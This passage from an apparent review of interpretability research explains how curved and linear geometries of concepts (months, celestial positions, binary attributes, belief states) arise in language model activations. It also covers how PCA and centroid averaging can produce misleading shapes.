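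Storan and colleagues extend the theory from intervals to any symmetry group. Here, a symmetry group is a set of rearrangements of the words that leave M unchanged and can be combined and undone. For the months, the rearrangements are shifts around the year. A shift turns a one-cycle sine into a mixture of the one-cycle sine and cosine, but never introduces a faster wave. Every group has minimal families of patterns like this pair, called its irreducible representations. Storan and colleagues prove that the coordinates of the embeddings must come from these families. The text determines how large each pattern is.

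They tested this on the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) in 371 chorales by Bach. The rearrangements are transposition, which moves every note by the same amount, and inversion, which turns a chord upside down and swaps major with minor. Averaging M over pairs of chords that these rearrangements turn into one another reduces it from 300 independent numbers to 19, but preserves 82% of its variation. The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one for major chords and one for minor. In the chorales, the rings follow the circle of fifths, the order in which musicians usually arrange keys. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 when the researchers shuffled the chords. In ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, the figures were 0.91 and 0.29.

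The researchers estimated the sizes of the patterns from the same data they were predicting, which makes a close fit easier. A test on held-out chorales is more convincing. Using only 12 chorales, the symmetric version predicted the embeddings of the rest with a similarity of 0.89. Using the raw counts, it took about 50 chorales to do as well.

The same kind of argument explains why principal components split WordNet's hierarchy from the top down. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, words closer together in the tree co-occur more often, and the symmetry is swapping the two branches below a node. The resulting eigenvectors are positive on one branch and negative on the other. A model can therefore separate plants from animals along one axis, and birds from fish along another, without any mechanism dedicated to hierarchy.

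The most striking example is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models 25 unfinished sentences, such as "on star maps X lies beside", about 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They fitted a linear map from the eight leading components of the activations to positions on the celestial sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting where it should be. In six of the models, the best layer explained 65–85% of the variance, with a median error of 12–21°. (A typical constellation has a radius of 10–15°.)

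For a sphere, the minimal families are the spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on its surface. The slowest family consists of the x, y and z coordinates, and the next two have five and seven members. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found these families in roughly the predicted order in five of the seven models. They conclude that the representation is a set of spherical harmonics rather than a sphere. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because although the faster waves bend the sphere into extra dimensions, as they bend the ring of months into a saddle, each point in the sky still has its own place on the surface.

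It is less certain that word statistics are the cause. In those five models, the angle between two objects explains only 40–58% of the variation in how similar their activations are. Storan and colleagues found no relation in Wikipedia between objects' positions in the sky and how often their names appear together, presumably because most mentions of these names have nothing to do with the sky. They did find one in four old stargazing guides, and embeddings built from those guides matched the true positions with a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 by chance. But they had selected the four from 24 astronomy books because their word counts correlated with sky positions, so some match was likely. In their simulations, embeddings built from 32 to 64 times as much such text matched the quality of the sphere in Mistral Large 2. That is only 4 to 8 million words, an amount that could easily be in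 a large model's training data.

Another possible explanation is that each prompt ends just where the model has to name a neighbour of X. Objects close together in the sky share many neighbours, so the model is about to give similar answers for them, and its activations could be similar for that reason alone. This would fit Berdnikov and Liokumovich's finding that the sphere almost vanishes from the leading components with prompts such as "the temperature of X is".

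### Features as spaces with distances

These theories predict a shape from the text. Modell and colleagues instead ask what we can infer about a concept from distances in its representation. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. A feature that is either present or absent has one value. Dog breed might have many separate values, with distances measured along a family tree. Hue is a circle, with distance measured around it.

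Like Gurnee and colleagues, they give each feature a strength as well as a value, and the direction of its contribution to the activation records the value. They make two assumptions about the directions:

- Values and directions correspond one to one, and a small change in the value makes only a small change in the direction. The directions then form a set with the same connections and holes as the feature, so hue produces a loop, however bent.
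- For nearby values at distance s, the cosine similarity of the directions is g(s²), where g is a smooth decreasing function that is the same everywhere on the feature.

If two unit vectors have cosine similarity g(s²), the squared distance between them is 2 − 2g(s²), which is close to −2g′(0)s² for small s. Each short step along the feature therefore becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long in the representation. Adding up the steps shows that the length of every path is multiplied by this same factor, so the shortest path between two feature values is also the shortest path along the manifold.

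The four-dimensional curve from the earlier comparison of ways to store 150 values shows why the steps have to be short. On that curve, values 30 apart are more similar than values 15 apart, so comparing endpoints directly would rank them in the wrong order. Measured along the curve, their distances are 4.53 and 2.27, the correct ratio of two to one.

Exponential decay, which Karkada and colleagues use for months and years, breaks the smoothness assumption because it makes the squared distance between close values proportional to their separation s instead of s². Each time the values are sampled twice as finely, the measured path becomes about 1.4 times as long, so its length grows without limit. Keeping only the slow waves makes the curve smooth again. This may be one reason Modell and colleagues usually had to reduce activations to a few dimensions before distances behaved as predicted.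 They suspect that real similarity is richer than their simple spaces capture, since the discarded dimensions often had clear structure too.

They tested three concepts, estimating path lengths by adding up short steps between nearby points. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the loop was nearly proportional to the number of days between dates, with a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for hue was weaker. In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 were almost perfectly in order along the curve, but the distances between them weren't proportional to the number of years. The distances fitted well (0.99) once the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year). GPT-2 was released in 2019.

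On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose the scale after the obvious one failed, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. But the uneven spacing conflicts with exact translation symmetry, which would make all one-year steps the same length.

The theorem is also no use for weekdays if a day has only seven possible values, because it relies on continuous paths between values, which don't exist between isolated points.

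### From the origin of a shape to its use

Modell and colleagues suggest that curved representations could be useful to a network. Later layers mostly read activations with dot products. A dot product with points on a straight line can only return a constant plus a multiple of the value represented, whereas a curve that bends through several dimensions allows many other functions, such as one that is high only near the year 1945. That may be why a network keeps such curves, but it can't be why they exist in word2vec, which has no later layers to read them. Word statistics are enough to produce the shape there, so finding the same shape in a language model is not evidence that the model computes with it.

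For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the only model with hardly any sphere in its representations of the sky, yet it can place over 70% of the objects within 1° when asked for their coordinates and allowed to reason. It does about as well as the other reasoning models tested, and its answers are much more precise than the positions encoded in any of the spheres. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the sphere is for.

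A shape that comes from word statistics can still be useful to the model, and Karkada and colleagues expect that many are. Testing whether the model uses a given shape requires an intervention. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted a curve to Llama 2-7b's representations of the release dates of songs, films and books. Moving activations along the curve changed the years that the model gave for these works, so the model uses information stored there. Showing that it uses the curve itself, and not just the flat subspace that contains it, would also require comparing points on the curve with points off it.

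## Models with binary variables and hidden states

Explanations based on word statistics often start from a continuous variable, such as the time of year. Other models start from variables with a finite number of values, such as yes/no concepts or the hidden states of a process that generates text. In neural networks, these discrete variables can produce activations that form straight lines, rings and filled triangles, as well as the separate clumps we might expect from the simplest statistical models. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) describes two of these simple models. Factor analysis has a continuous latent variable z and produces data of the form Fz + μ plus noise, which spread along a flat sheet. In its discrete counterpart, the Gaussian mixture, z picks one of k centres, and the data form clumps around them.

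### Yes/no concepts as straight directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives linear representations from binary concepts and next-word prediction. In its model, concepts such as "royal" and "male" are each 0 or 1, and together they determine the next word. A context settles only some of these concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles "royal" but not "male", so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

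The network gives each context x a vector f(x) and each word y a vector g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are therefore

f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose the concepts are independent, so that the odds of male against female are the same in every context that does not determine gender. If the network has learned these odds, f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) must equal f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman)) for every such context x. The two difference vectors can then differ only in directions orthogonal to f(x) for all of these contexts.

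This argument assumes that the odds of "man" against "woman" are the same even after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where both words should have a probability of zero and the text doesn't determine their ratio. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about training that doesn't require matching odds. A context that settles gender, such as "He is a", should make "queen" far less likely than "king". An exponential never quite reaches zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the two word vectors. Gradient descent on a loss of this kind converges on the single direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. This direction depends only on the contexts, so all word pairs that differ only in gender end up sharing it. The proof covers a simplified problem with one concept.

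In simulations with three to seven binary concepts, the difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, difference vectors for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, and those for the same concept were more alike, though less so than in the simulations. The theory assumes that the next word reveals the value of every concept, which is more plausible for "male" than for "sarcastic".

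The predicted geometry is a box. With three concepts, the eight possible words sit at its corners, and each concept is the direction of one set of parallel edges. But the contexts can lie anywhere in between. Suppose the difference v between the vectors for "king" and "queen" has length 1. Moving a context vector by αv then raises the log-odds of "king" over "queen" by α. If the odds start even, the probability of "king" over "queen" is 73% at α = 1, 88% at α = 2 and 95% at α = 3. So the concept has only two values, but a context's position along its direction varies smoothly with the model's confidence. The strengths that binary autoencoders discard could therefore reflect the model's confidence in a yes/no feature.

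*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) drops the restriction to binary concepts and still derives a linear relation between concepts and representations, so a linear representation isn't evidence that a concept is binary.

### Attributes that form a lattice

If each yes/no attribute has a direction, a concept that combines several attributes should be a region. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, develops this idea with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that derives concepts from a table of objects and attributes. Here is a small table of this kind:

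| | Flies | Has feathers | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
| Bat | yes | no | no |
| Trout | no | no | yes |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The attributes must be all those that the objects share, and the objects must be all those that have the attributes. This table has five formal concepts:

- all four animals, which share no attribute
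- the sparrow, penguin and trout, which lay eggs
- the sparrow and penguin, which have feathers and lay eggs
- the sparrow and bat, which fly
- the sparrow, which has all three attributes

"Has feathers" alone doesn't define a separate concept, because both feathered animals also lay eggs. The five concepts form a lattice, meaning that any two of them have a meet (the largest concept inside both) and a join (the smallest concept that contains both). The meet of the feathered animals and the flying animals is the sparrow. Their join is all four animals, because the penguin and the bat share no attribute. The join therefore includes the trout, which belongs to neither group.

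In Xiong's geometric version, attribute m has a direction dₘ and a threshold τₘ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v·dₘ ≥ τₘ. Each attribute defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and a concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. Xiong proves that these directions and thresholds always yield a lattice. But any yes/no table yields a lattice, even one made from random directions, so the theorem is not evidence about language models in particular.

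Xiong took nouns from five areas of WordNet, had GPT-4o fill in a table of their attributes, and fitted a direction and a threshold for each attribute in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Xiong scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for perfect predictions. The fitted directions scored 78–83% for animals, plants and food, and 70–75% for events and mental concepts. Random directions scored 45–50%.

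Xiong then used the directions to predict which concepts contain others, such as "bird" containing "eagle". The scores ranged from 57% to 77% and, in 14 of 15 comparisons, beat those of a simpler method based on averages. The examples of joins are mostly sensible. For instance, "dog" and "wolf" give "predator", "animal" and "canine". The meets are less convincing, since the top results for "horse" and "zebra" are "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a kind of zebra.

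The results support the claim that a flat boundary can separate nouns with an attribute from nouns without it. They are weaker evidence that models combine attributes as a lattice requires, and they don't show that the attributes are discrete inside the models. GPT-4o supplied the yes/no values and Xiong supplied the thresholds, while the models' activations vary by degree along each direction.

### Rings from lists of words

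Binary data can also produce curves. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks on what they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. Each input represents a short stretch of Wikipedia by 10,000 entries, one for each of the most common words after leaving out words like "the". An entry is 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't. The network compresses this list x into m dimensions and rebuilds it as

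x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the vector wᵢ for word i, so the network's estimate for that word is

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ), summed over all other words j

The sum is the interference from other words. Prieto and colleagues point out that this interference helps when it comes from words that tend to occur together. In the usual account of superposition, interference is instead noise, which a network keeps small and removes with the ReLU and a negative b.

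Suppose the network represents the twelve months in only two dimensions, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1/√6. The dot product of two months' vectors is one sixth of the cosine of the angle between them. If we ignore b, a text that mentions only January gives January an estimate of 0.17. If the text also mentions December and February, their interference raises January's estimate to 0.46, closer to the correct value of 1. July gets −0.46, which the ReLU turns into 0.

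The reconstruction of real words improves in the same way. The trained network barely reconstructs "Beatles" when it is the only word in the input, but related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test texts that contained "Beatles". When related words occur without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative b mostly prevent a false positive.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours this solution. If the network relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each word needs a vector of length about 1, so the squared weights for twelve months sum to about 12. For the ring, they sum to only 12 × 1/6 = 2. More generally, when the network projects the data onto m shared dimensions, the sum is m, however many words there are. Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of related words, such as sports and personal names, in a network with 200 dimensions.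 The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. Even words that the network reconstructed badly tended to fall in the right cluster, so a word's being in the right cluster doesn't prove that the network represents it accurately.

The months formed a ring in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and PCA of the twelve month entries in the raw binary data also gave a ring. As in Karkada and colleagues' theory of word vectors, the rings form because nearby months occur together more often.

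In a test on artificial data, a network arranged twelve binary features with cyclic correlations differently depending on its number of dimensions, m. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a ring. With six to ten, they formed opposed pairs, and with twelve, each had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

To generate these data, Prieto and colleagues picked a month, chose a random angle near that month's position on a circle, and switched on each feature with a probability that was highest for features near that angle. The variable behind the binary inputs was therefore continuous, but the ring doesn't depend on that. If each month had one fixed angle, the variable would have exactly twelve values, and the correlations would still be cyclic as long as each month sometimes switched on its neighbours' features.

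The researchers distinguish these rings from ones that a task requires. They call a feature "presence-coding" if a linear classifier can detect whether a property is present, and "value-coding" if a linear probe can read off a number, such as a coordinate. They trained one network to add whole numbers modulo 113 and another to give the direction from one US city to another. The inputs had no correlations that could produce a shape, but the representations of the numbers still formed rings and those of the cities formed a map. When the researchers kept only the value-coding directions, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% for addition and from 98% to 93% for cities. Removing only those directions reduced accuracy to 3% and 22%, respectively. The 113 numbers are discrete, so their ring reflects the cyclic arithmetic and not a continuous variable.

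Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern in which features occur together. A match would show that text statistics could have produced the shape, but the network might still use it in a calculation.

### Belief about a hidden state

A discrete variable can also have a continuous representation because the network has only partial information about the variable. For example, a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit has three hidden states, according to whether the next digit is a 0, a 1 or random. Someone who starts reading partway through has to work out the state from the digits. This process is a hidden Markov model, which moves between states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step.

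The reader's belief is a list η of the probabilities of the states. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

This is Bayes' rule combined with the move to the next state. Suppose all three states are equally likely at first, and the reader sees a 1. The process can't have been in the "0" state. It was in the "1" state with probability 1/3, which would certainly emit a 1 and lead to the "random" state. The other possibility is that it was in the "random" state, which would emit a 1 half the time and lead to the "0" state, for a joint probability of 1/6. Dividing both numbers by their total of 1/2 gives the second row of this table:

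| Digits seen | "0" state | "1" state | "Random" state | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of these beliefs give the same probability for the next digit but differ about later digits. Only the reader who has seen 1, 0, 1 knows that a 0 will follow the next digit. A good predictor must therefore track more than the next digit's probability.

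The three probabilities always add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. With more states, the triangle becomes a simplex, its higher-dimensional equivalent. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such simplexes in small transformers. One of their processes, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, and each token gives only partial information about the state. Within the triangle, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

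The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from this process and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle, so the fit hadn't created the pattern.

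They also tested a process with five states in which many different beliefs predict the same next token. Distances between the beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, whereas distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. This representation appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers. They didn't test whether the networks use these representations to update beliefs. The linear form isn't inevitable, since a transformer built by hand solves this task without it.

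*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how a one-layer transformer computes beliefs for processes like Mess3. Bayes' rule works through the tokens in order, but attention reads them all at once. The paper finds that attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only evidence. In one of the processes, the correction is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back. These corrections produce a different fractal from that of the correct beliefs, which appears only after the MLP. A shape in the middle of a network can therefore reflect how the network calculates something rather than the structure of the variable itself.

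Text depends on many hidden variables at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences with five hidden variables, where each of 432 tokens stood for a combination of five separate outputs. A single belief about all combinations of the variables' values would take 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs would take only two each, or ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance, and the planes for the five variables were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers added noise that made separate beliefs inadequate, the transformers still learned separate beliefs first and used more dimensions only later.

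This result resembles Fel and colleagues' Minkowski hypothesis. A belief about three states is a weighted average of the three corners of a triangle, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the activation is roughly a sum of such averages. The weights are probabilities, so mixtures of landmarks also have a clear meaning. Two of the five variables had a more general kind of state, whose beliefs don't fill a triangle.

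The evidence from ordinary language models is much weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, grouped the atoms of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups whose activations seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. The shape alone doesn't show that the model represents a mixture of states, because each atom may cover its own part of the shape. So Levinson tested whether an activation's position in the shape predicts next-token probabilities better than the best single atom does. It did for five of the 13 groups in at least one of two tests, and for none of three random groups. But even if random groups passed as often as the candidates, all three would fail about a quarter of the time.

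One of the five groups seems to distinguish first, second and third person, and it had the highest steering score, 0.42. But a random group reached 0.36, and position in the simplex had no advantage for interior points, where a mixture should matter most.

### A hidden variable planted in text

The true hidden variables in ordinary text are unknown, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight SAE atoms at each token. The atoms were nearly perpendicular and didn't tend to occur together in natural text. Jerpelea connected them only by arranging them in a ring. At each token, the steering stayed on the current atom with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours.

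Jerpelea then trained a new model, the student, on these documents alone. Two other students served as controls. One learned from unsteered text, and the other from text in which the process could jump from any state to any other.

The experiment separates the geometry of beliefs from the geometry of values. The geometry of beliefs has one point for each token, which represents the probabilities of all eight states at that moment. The geometry of values has one point for each state and concerns how the states are arranged. A network could give the eight states perpendicular directions, which would put them in no order, and still represent every belief perfectly.

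The student's beliefs were compared with those of an ideal observer that knew the rules of the process and the steered model's token probabilities. A linear probe on the student's activations explained 49% of the variance in the observer's beliefs. The probe identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the observer. For the control trained on random jumps, the probe explained 41% of the variance and identified the state 52% of the time, so most of the student's success came from recognising the current state from the text, without using the ring.

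For values, Jerpelea computed the centroid of the activations for each state. The student's eight centroids formed a ring in the correct order, but Jerpelea warns that traces of earlier states could produce this ring by themselves. Just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, for example, the activations may still carry traces of state 2. Because switches happen only between neighbours, these traces pull neighbouring centroids together.

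Jerpelea therefore recomputed the centroids using only tokens from before the first switch in each document. The ring disappeared from the first two principal components. But Jerpelea then searched for any plane in which the centroids follow a circle, and found one that explained 38% of their variance. The true order fitted better than all 2,519 other orders, while in the controls it ranked near the middle. The effect is modest, since the variance explained averages 29% (2/7) over all orders.

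Even this test may not fully separate values from beliefs, because the student can't rule out that the state has already switched. If it is certain of state 3 at one token, its best belief before reading the next is 95% for state 3 and 2.5% each for states 2 and 4. Averaging such beliefs over many tokens moves the centroid for state 3 slightly towards its neighbours, so the remaining ring could still come from beliefs about the states. Jerpelea also tested only one ring and made no interventions.

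Whichever explanation is right, the student's representations contain a ring even though the planted variable is discrete. No text in the corpus comes from a state halfway between 2 and 3, for example.

### One shape, different variables

A connected set of activations is therefore weak evidence that a variable is continuous. The day of the week has only seven values, but a network that infers it from incomplete evidence can have any degree of confidence in its answer. If the network represents that confidence, its activations will vary continuously. The centroids for the seven days can also form a ring without any uncertainty about the day, as in the earlier derivation from word counts.

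The absence of a curve is equally weak evidence that a variable is discrete. In Prieto and colleagues' artificial data, a continuous angle determined which months were likely to occur. But the network with twelve dimensions represented each month along a direction perpendicular to all the others, so a plot of those vectors would suggest twelve unrelated categories.

Sometimes the data don't determine what the hidden variable is. The 2024 paper on belief geometry notes that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks trained on some sequences learn representations like those of quantum theory, with far fewer dimensions than ordinary hidden states would need. The same sequences can therefore be described with many discrete states or with a few continuous coordinates.

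When the geometry of a model's activations fits two interpretations, the model's outputs can sometimes help distinguish them. Suppose an activation lies halfway along the straight line between the activations for 10°C and 20°C. It could represent an even split of belief between those two temperatures, or it could represent an intermediate temperature. In the first case, the model should predict 10 or 20 and rarely 15. In the second, it should predict 15 most often.

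## Telling a real shape from an artefact of the analysis

A ring or an arch in a plot can come from the activations or from the way a researcher processed them. PCA and averaging activations into centroids can each produce a smooth curve even when the data contain no such curve.

### How PCA turns a staircase into an arch

Suppose a network represents five periods of history with four on/off features, "after 1800", "after 1850", "after 1900" and "after 1950", each with its own perpendicular direction. The five periods are then

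(0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1)

This is a staircase that makes a right-angled turn at every step. PCA gives it these coordinates:

| Period | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| 1800–1850 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| 1850–1900 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 1900–1950 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| After 1950 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

The points form a neat U, and the two components account for 84% of the variance. From top to bottom, the values in one column of the table follow half a cycle of a cosine wave, and those in the other follow a full cycle.

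A random walk gives the same result, because random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. They proved that, for long walks, principal component k is a cosine with k half-cycles and accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first three account for 61%, 15% and 7%. Plotting any two components therefore gives a smooth, regular curve, even though the walk has no underlying shape. If the walk must end where it began, the plot is a ring.

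Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. David Kendall came across it in 1970 while trying to put archaeological finds in order, and ecologists and psychologists also found it in their data. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes analysed how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 669 occasions in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances between points, and got two horseshoes, one for each party.

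Their explanation assumes that the members of a party lie along a straight line from left to right and that each bill divides the line at a random point. Two members then disagree on a share of bills equal to the distance between them. This is the staircase again, with one step for each bill. The researchers also replaced each distance d with 1 − e^(−d), because they trusted only the short distances. They proved that the leading components are then close to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), where x runs from 0 to 1 along the line. The bend appears because the replacement understates long distances. With the exact distances, the method would have returned a straight line.

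PCA only rotates the data and drops some dimensions, so an arch in the plot means that the points really don't lie on a straight line. The staircase does turn, but in sharp corners through four dimensions rather than in a smooth arc through two. An arch is therefore good evidence that the values have an order and that distance levels off as values get further apart, but it is only weak evidence of a smooth curve.

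Checking how much variance the plot leaves out can help tell a real shape from an artefact. A flat circle has all its variance in two components, whereas a closed random walk has only about 61%. But the rippled curves that Karkada and colleagues predicted from text statistics also spread their variance over a series of faster waves, so this check can't distinguish them from a staircase.

### What averaging hides

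Centroids can form a curve even when no individual activation lies near it. Suppose a network sorts temperatures into three separate clusters, cold at (−1, 0), mild at (0, 1) and hot at (1, 0), and that higher temperatures make the hotter clusters more likely:

| Temperature | Cold | Mild | Hot | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 100% | 0% | 0% | (−1, 0) |
| 10°C | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | (−0.5, 0.375) |
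| 20°C | 25% | 50% | 25% | (0, 0.5) |
| 30°C | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% | (0.5, 0.375) |
| 40°C | 0% | 0% | 100% | (1, 0) |

The five centroids lie exactly on a smooth arch, but the activations touch it only at its two ends. Averaging also makes a thick cloud look like a thin line, because the mean of 100 activations has a tenth of their random scatter.

Bassi and Tomar (2026) state this caveat about their own method in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. They computed centroids for several ordered quantities in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. For the nesting depth of brackets, a single direction accounted for over 90% of the variance among the centroids, which they describe as a one-dimensional manifold. But in Gemma-2-2B, the centroids for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and far from the centroid for depth 0. Two clusters, one for tokens inside brackets and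 one for tokens outside, would produce a similar percentage. Their probes for depth reached 99% accuracy on the training data but only 53–57% on new data.

They found the opposite combination for the size of numbers. Linear probes explained 54–69% of the variance in size on new text at the best layers, but the centroids needed four or five components and showed no clear order. A linear probe can therefore recover a quantity from a network even when the quantity's values don't lie along a simple curve.

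Bassi and Tomar then swapped the three leading centroid directions between tokens with different values. In Gemma-2-2B, this cut a probe's accuracy on Python indentation from 93% to 43%, while swapping three random directions had no effect. The test is less demanding than it looks, because the averages differ most along these directions, so a probe trained on the same labels was likely to rely on them. It also measures the swap's effect on the probe's answers, not on the model's.

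The simplest remedy is to plot the individual activations in the same plane as the centroids and check whether any lie between the centroids, as occupancy tests of weekday representations do.

### Scoring rival shapes

PCA leaves the researcher to decide what a plot looks like. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start instead with a list of candidate shapes and score each one. Their method, SMDS for short, takes activations xᵢ with known values yᵢ, such as dates scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart two values should be. For a circle of radius 1, the rule is the straight-line distance between two points on it:

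d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π · min(|yᵢ − yⱼ|, 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ|))

SMDS then finds the matrix W, which projects activations into three dimensions, that minimises

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)², summed over all pairs

The score is the "stress" on activations not used to fit W. Stress is the sum of the squared errors in distance divided by the sum of the squared target distances, so a perfect fit scores 0.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes. Two are lines and two are semicircles, with one of each spaced ordinarily and the other logarithmically. The remaining three are a circle, a ring of separate steps, and a set of clusters that are all equally far apart. Their prompts describe what three people did and when, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "The first person that took a bus was".

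A circle usually fitted dates best at the last token of these prompts. Lengths of time and frequencies fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, so that the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years. The researchers warn that they may have caused this result by spacing these values logarithmically in the dataset. When the same descriptions ended with "The only person born in spring is", the best shape for dates changed from a circle to clusters, so the shape at that token depends on the question as well as the concept.

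A control with shuffled labels shows that the fits aren't simply overfitting. For lengths of time, the negative logarithm of stress (higher is better) was between 2.2 and 2.6 with the true labels and about 0.5 with shuffled ones. Choosing between shapes is harder because their scores are often close. The researchers repeated the comparison on 500 resampled versions of the data and found that the best-scoring shape for each task was statistically distinct from the others. Resampling makes a small difference more certain without making it larger.

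The scores are probably close because W is so flexible. If a network gives the seven days of the week perpendicular directions, W can send them to any seven points in three dimensions. It can put them on a circle in calendar order, on a circle in alphabetical order, or on a straight line, all with zero stress. SMDS thus measures which distances a linear map can extract from the activations, and these may differ from the distances between the activations themselves. W can't produce seven equally distant clusters, because at most four points can be equally distant in three dimensions. This puts the cluster shape at a disadvantage whenever a variable has many values, although Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions.

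They also added noise to the activations in the first layer. Noise in as few as two of the dimensions SMDS found made the model's answers worse, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently uses the information in those dimensions, but the noise would have made its answers worse whether or not the dates formed a circle.

### Fitting a curve among other features

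The Manifold Probe, which Modell used to find the curve for release dates in Llama 2-7b, also relies on linear maps but recovers distances in the activation space. It assumes that an activation is the sum of a point φ(z) on the curve for one concept and a remainder that varies independently of z. For release dates, z is the year.

The probe begins by searching for a function of the year, f(z), that a weighted sum of the activation can predict. It minimises

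Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The λ₁ term keeps the weights small, and the λ₂ term keeps f smooth. f must also have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. The probe then fits another function, uncorrelated with the one before, and repeats this step.

Next, it regresses the activations on each function to find the vector uₖ by which an activation moves when fₖ rises by 1. The estimated curve is

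φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

SMDS lacks this regression. If the days of the week had perpendicular directions, the vectors uₖ would all have the same length, and the probe would place the days equally far apart after fitting all six functions.

Modell applied the probe to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, fitting it on half of them. At layer 16, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year. Modell then rotated the five leading functions so that each was zero over as much of the range as possible, and the rotated functions separated the decades. On the other half of the works, weighted sums of the activations explained 34–44% of the variance in these rotated functions. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the rotated functions picked out individual states. A defender of straight features could therefore describe the curve as a few features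 for different decades, much as ten dictionary features reproduced Gurnee and colleagues' curve for character counts.

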